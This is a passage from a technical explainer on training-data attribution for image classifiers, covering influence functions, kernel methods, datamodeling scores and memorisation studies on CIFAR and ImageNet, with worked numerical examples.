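# Training-data attribution and kernel-based explanations of image classifiers

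## What it means to trace a prediction to training images

An image classifier is a computer program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "fish". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from a large set of labelled pictures, the training set. Training-data attribution gives every training example a score for its part in one output of a trained network. The query image is the picture whose prediction needs explaining. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) gives a practical use for these scores, which is tracing a wrong prediction to mislabelled training images so that someone can correct them. A related group of methods uses functions called kernels to find which images a trained network treats as alike. The two groups share much of their mathematics, and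 their answers are easy to confuse.

### Training an image classifier

A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for fish become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how wrong these probabilities are. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In this example, the loss is about 0.41 if the picture shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a fish.

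Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly, and each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

w_new = w_old − ε ∇L(w_old)

The number ε is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so the usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of images each time. An epoch is one pass through all the images, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

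Two datasets recur in this field. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Among the networks used, ResNet is a family whose skip connections add a block's input to its output, which makes very deep versions trainable. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 counts the layers. Inception-v1, which Google researchers built in 2014, runs filters of several sizes side by side, and researchers who study the internals of vision networks have examined it unusually closely.

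*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) trains a ResNet-9 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 24 epochs in batches of 512, which takes fewer than 1,200 steps. A network that trains this quickly can be retrained thousands of times, which is why so much of the evidence on attribution comes from CIFAR-10.

### Three questions about one prediction

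The counterfactual question is what the network would have output if a given image had been missing from the training set. Anyone with enough computing power can check the answer by retraining the network without that image.

The decomposition question is whether the existing network's output equals a sum with one term for each training image. An image's term need not match the effect of removing that image and retraining. For example, if the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same dog, both may have large terms for a query image that resembles them. But retraining without one of them would hardly change the output, because the new network would still learn from the other.

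The similarity question is which images the network treats as alike. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) measures this by how far the output for one image moves when the weights are adjusted just enough to change the output for another. The measure does not use labels, and neither image has to come from the training set. The paper rejects influence functions, which use gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a training image, as a measure of similarity because they depend on the loss. When labels are noisy, the gradient of the loss at the end of training points in random directions.

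Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that judging attributions by looking at the top-scoring images is subjective and unreliable, because visual resemblance does not fully capture how one image affects the network's behaviour on another. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that, for generative models, retrieval by similarity generally measures correlation, while attribution aims to measure causal contribution.

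### The leave-one-out effect

The simplest counterfactual removes a single image. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out effect of a training image z on a query q as a difference between two losses:

effect of z on q = (loss on q after training without z) − (loss on q after training with z)

A positive value means that removing z raises the loss, so z was helping the prediction. For an output such as a logit, where higher means more support, the order of subtraction is reversed. Statisticians have used this idea for regression models since at least 1982, calling it case deletion diagnostics. Computing the value for each of n training images requires training n + 1 networks, or 50,001 for CIFAR-10.

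A worse difficulty is that training on the same images can give different networks, which the definition doesn't account for. The random starting weights and the order of the batches vary between runs, and either is enough to change the loss on a query. The difference in loss between a run with an image and a run without it therefore mixes the effect of the image with random variation. Averaging over many runs reduces this variation, but slowly. By Hammoudeh and Lowd's account, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs.

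Nguyen and colleagues tested whether leave-one-out effects can be distinguished from training noise. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on 500 CIFAR-10 images and computed the effect for all 250,000 pairs of a training and a test image, using ten runs per training set and five checkpoints from each run. They then tested whether each effect differed from zero. The average p-value was 0.692 when the starting weights varied and 0.487 when only the batch order did; pure noise would give about 0.5. On a simpler task, three classes of handwritten digits with 150 training images, varying only the batch order gave an average of 0.025, so the effects there were mostly real. With a larger vision transformer, that average rose to 0.786. The CIFAR-10 result is discouraging even though the training set was small, because a single image should matter more among 500 than among 50,000. A minority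 of pairs showed stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those.

One response is to include the randomness of training in the definition of influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible networks, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. That change can involve more than the mean. In their small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction modestly but made the predictions of different runs spread far apart.

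Estimating even the mean directly takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, needed 2,550 runs to test 50 single removals on a small language model with 1,024 training sequences, repeating everything over 50 random seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that measured agreement between attribution scores and retrained networks drops sharply when the retraining leaves out just one example, which suggests that the reference value itself is hard to obtain.

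### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many images at once gives a stronger signal. Park and colleagues used this idea in the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard test of an attribution method. The tester retrains the network on random subsets of the training set, commonly half of it each time, and records each retrained network's output for the query. The attribution method predicts each output by summing the scores it gave to the images in that subset. The tester then computes the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which compares only their rank order, and averages it over many queries to get the LDS.

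Four subsets are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Subset | Predicted output | Rank | Retrained output | Rank | Difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |

With m subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, because the method swapped subsets 1 and 3 and ranked the others correctly.

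Since only ranks count, predictions of 2, 5, 1 and 900 would also have scored 0.8. Deng and colleagues list this as one of the weaknesses of the LDS, because a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. They also question adding up scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related images generally has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. The two dog photographs would be such a group, and adding individual scores cannot account for the extra effect.

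Training noise also affects the LDS. Vary and colleagues retrained their ResNet-9 on 300 random subsets, each containing half of CIFAR-10, 40 times per subset. For the median query, repeating the training on the same subset produced 3.43 times as much variance as changing the subset. They show that such noise divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + 3.43/R), where R is the number of runs averaged per subset. A perfect attribution method would therefore reach only about 0.48 with one run per subset, and about 0.77 with the customary five. So an LDS of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 may be much better than it sounds, and scores from papers that averaged different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. With two runs per subset, Vary and colleagues can estimate the noise and correct for it.

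The number of subsets also matters, because the Spearman correlation from a small sample is biased. Their correction for this bias changes the 0.8 from the four subsets in the table to 1.0, which mainly shows how little can be learned about one query from four subsets. The correction works well when averaged over many queries. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from four subsets was within about 3 per cent of the value from all 300.

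### Kernels and the tangent kernel

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. It equals an inner product in some feature space, which means that some function φ turns each input x into a list of numbers φ(x) such that K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), the sum of the products of matching entries.

A kernel machine is a model that predicts from such similarities. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, writes it as

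y = g( Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b )

where x is the query, the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, training sets the coefficients aᵢ and b, and g is an optional further function. Leave out g and the model answers the decomposition question by its very form, with one term per training example plus a constant. In most applications, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) notes, people choose the kernel by hand. A common choice is a bell curve of the distance between two inputs, so that the nearest training examples account for the output.

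A trained network supplies a kernel of its own. Take the gradient of its output f, rather than of its loss, with respect to all the weights, once at each of two inputs. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is the inner product of the two:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This formula comes from considering a single step of gradient descent. A step on training image xᵢ moves the weights by −ε ℓᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on xᵢ. To a first approximation, the output on any other image x then changes by −ε ℓᵢ K(x, xᵢ). The eNTK thus measures how strongly training on one image affects the output on another.

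This kernel of a finite network is called "empirical" to distinguish it from the neural tangent kernel that Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 to study very wide networks. The eNTK changes with the weights, so each checkpoint has a different one, and summing them over the training run gives the path kernel. For each pair of images, a classifier with ten logits has a 10 × 10 table of eNTK values, one value for each pair of logits. Charpiat and colleagues also divide the kernel by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1 and prevents an image with a large gradient from looking similar to everything.

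A model with two weights shows that the three questions can have different answers. Let f(x) = w · x, and let the training set be point A = (1, 0) with target +1 and point B = (1, 1) with target −1. The query is q = (4, 1). The gradient of f with respect to the weights is the input, so the eNTK is the dot product of two inputs, which gives K(q, A) = 4 and K(q, B) = 5. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, ends at w = (1, −2). That equals 3A − 2B, so the model is a kernel machine with coefficients 3 and −2, and its output on the query is 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 2. Retraining without B gives w = (1, 0) and an output of 4, and retraining without A gives w = (−½, −½) and an output of −2.5.

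| | Point A | Point B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the query (eNTK) | 4 | 5 |
| Similarity as a cosine | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Term in the sum | +12 | −10 |
| Leave-one-out effect on the output | +4.5 | −2 |

B is the more similar point by the raw kernel, and A by the cosine. The terms add up exactly to the output, but they are several times larger than the effects of removing the points, because the two terms largely cancel. Removing B lowers A's coefficient from 3 to 1. Terms and removal effects differ this much with only two points and two weights, so we shouldn't read a term in a sum over a million photographs as the effect of deleting that photograph.

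### Other ways of explaining a vision network

Most other explanations are based on the query's pixels or the network's internals rather than the training set. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. The simplest kind displays the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels. The map marks a region but doesn't show which property of that region mattered.

Concept vectors start from a property that a person has picked, such as stripes. A researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, records a layer's activations (the numbers its units produce) for each picture, and fits a linear boundary between the two sets. The concept vector is the direction that crosses this boundary. Shifting activations along it shows whether stripes raise the logit for "zebra".

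Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. An optimiser starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, until the image shows, say, curves or fur. The method works poorly when a unit responds to several unrelated things, as many do. Sparse autoencoders address this problem by training a second network to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of features, with only a few active for any one image, in the hope that each feature will match one recognisable property.

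A circuit is a set of units or features, and the weights connecting them, that carries out an identifiable part of a network's computation. An example is a group of edge detectors that feed a curve detector. Researchers worked out some of the first circuits by hand in Inception-v1.

Prototype networks come closest to training-data attribution. They compare patches of the query image with a limited set of learned prototypes, usually tied to patches of real training images, and add up the similarities to reach a label. A designer must choose this architecture before training, so it cannot explain an existing network. The scores measure similarity, not how the prediction would change if the image behind a prototype were removed from the training set.

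## Influence functions and the dog-versus-fish classifier

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to estimate leave-one-out effects from a single trained network by adapting the influence function, a tool statisticians developed in the 1970s. Its best-known experiment compares two classifiers that tell dogs from fish.

### Deriving the formula

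Removing an image is an all-or-nothing change, which calculus cannot handle directly. The derivation therefore gives the training image z a small extra weight δ in the training loss. Let R(w) be the average loss over the n training images, and let ŵ be the weights that minimise it. With the extra weight, training minimises

R(w) + δ L(z, w)

and ends at new weights ŵ(δ). At δ = 0 these are the original weights. At δ = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z.

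The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small δ

∇R(ŵ(δ)) + δ ∇L(z, ŵ(δ)) = 0

The implicit function theorem guarantees that ŵ(δ) changes smoothly with δ, provided that the Hessian H of R is invertible at ŵ. Both sides can then be differentiated. At δ = 0 this gives

H ŵ′(0) + ∇L(z, ŵ) = 0, and so ŵ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, ŵ)

The chain rule turns this movement of the weights into a change in the loss on a query q:

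influence of z on q = −∇L(q, ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, ŵ)

The result is the rate at which the query's loss changes as z gains weight. Multiplying it by −1/n gives the estimated leave-one-out effect, which is positive when z helps the prediction.

Without H⁻¹, the formula would be an inner product of two loss gradients. For a network with one output, that is the eNTK multiplied by the derivatives of the two losses with respect to that output. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. z has little influence in directions where the other images' losses curve steeply, because it can't move the weights as far there as in flatter directions.

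Koh and Liang showed why H⁻¹ matters using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, to tell 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help a query 7 and every training 1 appeared to harm it, because pixel values are never negative and so the inner product of two images is never negative either. With H⁻¹ included, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

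### Removing 6 from a mean

The mean of 1, 2 and 6 gives a simple example. The model is a single weight w, with loss ½(w − z)² on each number z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 3. At w = 3, the gradient of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The influence of 6 on w is therefore 3, and multiplying this by −1/3 gives a predicted change in w of −1 when 6 is removed. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

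The estimated and actual changes differ because the formula extrapolates linearly from δ = 0. In this example the exact solution is w = (3 + 6δ)/(1 + δ), whose slope is 3 at δ = 0 but 6.75 at δ = −1/3. Removing 6 also removes its share of the curvature, leaving two thirds of the original, so the actual change is the estimate of −1 divided by ⅔, or −1.5.

For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so the error is negligible with 50,000 numbers. But in a network, a single unusual image can account for most of the curvature in some direction, and the estimate is then much smaller than the true change, however large the training set is.

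Estimating the effect on a query's loss requires a second linear approximation. If the query is 4, removing 6 raises its loss from 0.5 to 3.125, an increase of 2.625. The formula gives an increase of 1, which has the right sign but is too small.

### Damping and EK-FAC

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has over 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided forming it by approximating H⁻¹∇L(q) through repeated multiplications of the Hessian by a vector, each of which takes little more computation than a gradient. This is done once per query, and the inner product of the result with each training image's gradient then gives that image's score. One of their two solvers, now usually called LiSSA, saves time by estimating the Hessian from randomly sampled images at each step.

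The Hessian of a real network may not have a usable inverse. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse divides its component in that direction by the eigenvalue. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, at a point where some eigenvalues are close to zero or negative. Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. If three eigenvalues are 10, 0.001 and −0.005, the undamped inverse multiplies the gradient's components by 0.1, 1,000 and −200, so one nearly flat direction dominates and another has the wrong sign. With λ = 0.01, the multipliers are about 0.1, 91 and 200.

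Damping also changes what the formula estimates, because it is equivalent to penalising movement away from the current weights. With a very large λ, the formula reduces to a scaled inner product of gradients. Most later work also replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which leaves out the network's own second derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues.

EK-FAC makes the inverse of G affordable by approximating it layer by layer. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the steps. The method first ignores any curvature that links weights in different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, each image's gradient is made up of products between the activations a that enter the layer and the gradient g at the layer's outputs. If a and g are treated as uncorrelated, the block becomes

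G ≈ A ⊗ Y

where A is the average of aaᵀ, Y is the average of ggᵀ, and ⊗ multiplies each entry of A by the whole of Y. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while A and Y have a million each. Inverting A and Y separately is enough to invert the block.

K-FAC, an older method, estimates the curvature in each direction as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of Y, which is inaccurate when activations and gradients are correlated. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one, adds λ and divides by the result. EK-FAC can reuse these measurements for every query, whereas LiSSA starts again for each one and may need thousands of steps. The Bayesian influence function, a more recent variant, avoids computing the inverse by sampling weights near the trained ones.

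### Agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on regularised logistic regression, which meets its assumptions because the loss is strictly convex and so has a single minimum. They trained a model on 55,000 MNIST images of all ten digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, they retrained the model with only that training image removed. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely.

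They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST, using λ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. That is high for a network that violates the assumptions, but the test was lenient because the network was tiny, the correlation covered only the top-ranked images, and each retraining continued from the existing weights for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch.

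### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained on 900 dog images and 900 fish images from ImageNet. One was Inception v3, a successor to Inception-v1, with every layer frozen except the last. Training only that layer amounts to logistic regression on the frozen layers' features, so the loss was convex again. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel machine that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Its kernel was a bell-curve function of the distance between two images' pixels. An SVM's loss has no second derivative at its corner, so they used a smoothed version to compute influence. In a separate MNIST test, influence computed this way correlated at 0.95 with the effect of retraining.

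*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* compares an SVM and an Inception model on a test image of a clownfish that both classified correctly. For the SVM, a training image's influence shrank as its pixel distance from the test image grew, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and images of either animal could help or harm. Inception's two most helpful training images showed the distinctive look of clownfish, while the SVM's resembled the test image only superficially. Another version of the paper reports that Inception's fifth most helpful image was a dog.

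The formula shows how a training image of a dog can help the model classify a fish. If the dog's features, weighted by the inverse Hessian, point the opposite way from the query's, then training the model to label that image "dog" pushes the query towards "fish". A search for images similar to the query would not return that dog image.

The comparison covers only one query, and the claim about clownfish is based on looking at two images. Because the rest of the network was frozen, the scores measure only how the 1,800 images affected the last layer. They can't identify the images from which Inception learned its features.

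A second experiment on the same network gives stronger evidence, because it checks the formula's predictions by retraining. Koh and Liang differentiated the influence with respect to a training image's pixels to find how to alter that image to raise the loss on a chosen test image. They made changes too small to see and retrained the last layer. The network had originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and they attacked each of these separately, with its own altered training set. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591, or 57 per cent. Altering two flipped 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one.

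Two further tests had known answers but did not use images. In one, Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a set of 20,000 hospital patients, so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. A model trained on these records made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four children left in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

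The other test used self-influence to find wrong labels. Self-influence is the estimated change in an example's loss when that example is removed from the training set. A model usually fits a wrong label only because it trained on that example, so mislabelled examples should have high self-influence. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10 per cent of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking the emails, starting with those highest in self-influence. Over 40 repetitions, this repaired the dataset faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first or checking in random order.

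### Fragility in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether influence estimates still agree with retraining in larger networks. They began with an iris-flower classifier small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

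For image networks, the researchers took the 40 training images estimated to have the most influence on a test image, then continued training with one of them left out at a time, for 6 per cent of the original steps. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. LeNet and VGG are older convolutional designs.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image |
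| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network from Koh and Liang | 0.87 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The decline with depth is clear, but each number comes from one test image and 40 removals, so the smaller differences mean little. The effect of weight decay is also less consistent than the iris result suggests. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had a higher correlation without weight decay for the highest-loss image. On MNIST, estimates were accurate for the most influential training images but poor for low-scoring ones, which supports the view that Koh and Liang's test was lenient.

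On ImageNet, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues themselves gave a reason to doubt the comparison. When they continued training for the same two epochs with every image included, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is very unlikely to have so large an effect, so they had mostly measured the effect of more training. They suggested removing groups of images instead, as datamodels do. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also re-examined the metrics and validation procedures used in these experiments.

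### A different question from retraining

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts. The largest parts arise because influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and only the last two are calculation errors.

The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights. It can be large. The two-weight model from the previous section fits its training points A and B exactly, so the gradient of the loss is zero at each point, and the influence function gives zero for both. Continuing to train without B changes nothing, because the model already fits A. But retraining from zero without B changes the output on the query from 2 to 4.

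The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the weights near their current values. The non-convergence gap exists because training usually stops before the network converges, so further training changes the network whether or not an image is missing. The remaining parts are linearisation error and solver error. Linearisation error caused the discrepancy in the mean of 1, 2 and 6, and solver error comes from approximating the inverse.

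Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that includes the first three differences by design, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(w, xᵢ), f(ŵ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, w) + (λ/2) ‖w − ŵ‖²

Here D measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the existing network. The first term keeps predictions on the training set as they were, the second worsens the fit to z, and the third keeps the weights close to ŵ. So the PBRF describes the existing network edited to fit one image less well while changing as little else as possible.

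They removed randomly chosen training images from a tenth of MNIST and compared the influence estimates with all three references. For a ResNet-20, the estimates had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from scratch, 0.02 with continued training and 0.81 with the PBRF. For AlexNet, an earlier convolutional network, the correlations were −0.16, 0.51 and 0.99. Across their tasks, which also included regression and language modelling, the three gaps were larger than the two errors.

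Influence estimates agree closely with the PBRF partly because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF to match the formula's assumptions. The agreement still shows that the linear approximation and the solver work reasonably well in these networks. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled images. Claims about what a network newly trained without an image would do need separate evidence.

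### Influence over many training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another reply to the fragility results. In their view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", so even a method that correctly predicts the average effect can be expected to correlate poorly with results from a few retrained networks.

They also derive the influence function without assuming a single minimum. Their starting point is unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every step of a training run to find how the final weights respond to weakening one image. Call this response r. Averaged over batches, and leaving aside a constant factor, each step with learning rate ε updates it as

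r_new = r_old − ε (H r_old − ∇L(z))

The response stops changing when H r = ∇L(z), so r = H⁻¹∇L(z). This is again the influence function, evaluated at whichever local minimum the run reached. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the response converges to this value, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. They assume that the learning rate shrinks over time and that the weights settle into a minimum quickly enough. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training.

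Shifting each of several trained networks by r/n therefore gives approximate samples of the networks that training without z would produce. On MNIST, they used this to choose images whose removal would make training runs agree more closely, and retraining confirmed the prediction. But the theorem describes the effect of slightly weakening an image, so applying it to full removal is still an extrapolation. In the two-point model, for example, weakening B by any amount short of complete removal leaves the solution unchanged.

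Tests that remove many images at once fit the noise explanation. Zhu and Cangelosi retrained networks on 100 random halves of each training set and measured the LDS of influence functions. It was 0.50 for a small network on MNIST, 0.47 on a similar collection of clothing images, 0.46 for a ResNet-50 on 102 kinds of flower, and 0.43 for a vision transformer on 101 kinds of food. The scores stayed well above zero in much larger networks, although removing single images had shown almost no agreement for a ResNet-20.

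### When only the final model is available

People who download a published network often can't retrain it, because they don't have the training procedure. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution should then measure how sensitive the finished model is to each image, because the image's contribution to the original training can't be measured. As a gold standard, they train the finished model further, once with the full dataset and once without the image, then compare the outputs and average over many random batch orders. Comparing the two runs cancels the effect of the extra training itself, which had dominated the ImageNet results of Basu and colleagues.

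The study tested eight gradient-based methods on tabular, image and text data, averaging over 100 batch orders. The simplest, a first-order method, takes the inner product of two gradients and ignores curvature. After a little further training, it usually agreed best with the gold standard, but its agreement then declined. For influence functions computed with LiSSA or a similar solver, agreement held steady or improved as training continued but never reached the first-order methods' peak. This makes sense because brief training is little more than a step along the gradient, and curvature matters only over longer distances.

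For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, agreement was much lower for every method. Wei and colleagues concede that the scores there may not resemble the effects of further training at all. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA here but worse on three of the four tabular datasets. Earlier comparisons based on full retraining had generally favoured influence functions over first-order methods, so the choice of reference affects which method looks best.

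### Wrong labels in digits and X-rays

Finding wrong labels is easier than predicting the size of an effect, because the bad examples only need to rank near the top. Zhu and Cangelosi computed self-influence on the original MNIST training set and inspected the 20 highest-scoring images. They judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including several 3s that looked more like 8s.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, looked for labelling errors concentrated in one group, such as when annotators systematically mislabel one kind of patient. They kept only the 4s and 9s in MNIST, relabelled 20 per cent of the 9s as 4s, and trained a network with three convolutional layers. They averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network misclassified. To save computation, they used only the diagonal of the Hessian, a cruder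 approximation than EK-FAC.

At a threshold of 0.5, the scores flagged almost 90 per cent of the wrong labels and 0.4 per cent of the correct ones. That would be about 1,070 of the 1,190 altered images and some 40 others, so a person checking the list would waste little time on correct labels.

The method worked less well on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after changing 20 per cent of the positive labels to negative. They computed the Hessian for the last layer only. Mislabelled X-rays again tended to score higher, but many correctly labelled ones also scored high. In the one misclassified case they show in detail, three of the ten most harmful training images had altered labels. If the classes were roughly balanced, about one label in ten would be wrong, so we would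 expect about one altered label among the ten by chance. The higher count is suggestive, but it comes from a single case.

They attribute the weaker result partly to the last-layer Hessian and partly to the difficulty of the X-rays. They did not compare influence with ranking by training loss, a method that takes less computation and that influence had outperformed in Koh and Liang's spam experiment. It is therefore unclear how much the influence calculation added on either dataset.

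## Memorised images in ImageNet and CIFAR-100

When researchers retrain a network with one image left out, training noise is often larger than the effect they want to measure. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) avoided this problem by leaving out many images at a time and using every training run to estimate the effect of every image. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of ImageNet and CIFAR-100 to find the images that a network labels correctly only if it has trained on them. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, with 500 training images each.

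### The memorisation score

The memorisation score of a training image z is a difference between two probabilities:

mem(z) = P(network labels z correctly, trained with z) − P(network labels z correctly, trained without z)

Suppose that 95 per cent of networks trained with a photograph label it correctly, but only 20 per cent of those trained without it do. Its memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An ordinary photograph scores close to zero, because the network can learn to label it correctly from the other images. The score is a form of self-influence, measured in accuracy instead of loss. It concerns only the label, so a high score is not evidence that the weights contain a copy of the picture.

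The influence score of a training image z on a test image is calculated by the same subtraction, but with accuracy measured on the test image. If networks label a test photograph correctly 70 per cent of the time with z in the training set and 45 per cent without it, the influence of z is 0.25.

Measuring these scores by removing one image at a time is impractical, because a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per image, or five million runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the training set. With 4,000 networks, each image is in about 2,800 of the training sets and missing from about 1,200. The estimated score is the difference in accuracy on that image between the two groups of networks, which in the example would be 2,660 correct out of 2,800 against 240 out of 1,200. They scored the other images by regrouping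 the same networks.

With t networks, the mean squared error is provably at most about 1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t), so the typical error is below 0.035 for the 4,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and below 0.05 for the 2,000 trained on ImageNet. The method uses no gradients or Hessian, so it doesn't rely on the assumptions behind influence functions. But it takes a lot of computation. Each ImageNet network took roughly 50 hours to train on eight graphics processors, or about 800,000 processor-hours for all of them. Datamodels, the subject of the next section, fit a regression to training runs of this kind.

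Training on random subsets of 70 per cent of the images also changes what the score measures. Removing one of two nearly identical photographs from the full training set changes little, but in the random subsets the other is also missing 30 per cent of the time. If a network classifies both correctly only when trained on at least one of them, each scores 0.3. With three such photographs, each would score 0.09.

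### Removing the memorised images

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images (36 per cent) scored above 0.25 with a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent scored 0.3 or more. MNIST had far fewer high-scoring images, as one would expect, because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while those near one looked unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

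Removing the memorised 32 per cent of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. This suggests that memorising these images is not mere overfitting, since a network should then do about as well without them. Removing equally many random images lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, probably, according to Feldman and Zhang, because most of those images are easy and add nothing. The gap is small and rests on five runs per setting, but the memorised group included the mislabelled images, whose removal should, if anything, have raised accuracy.

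### What the high-influence pairs look like

Feldman and Zhang then searched for test images that depended on particular training images. They kept same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. A lower influence threshold would have let in more pairs by chance, because there are millions of candidates. At 0.15, two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 networks yielded 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 per cent of each list also appeared on the other.

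| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
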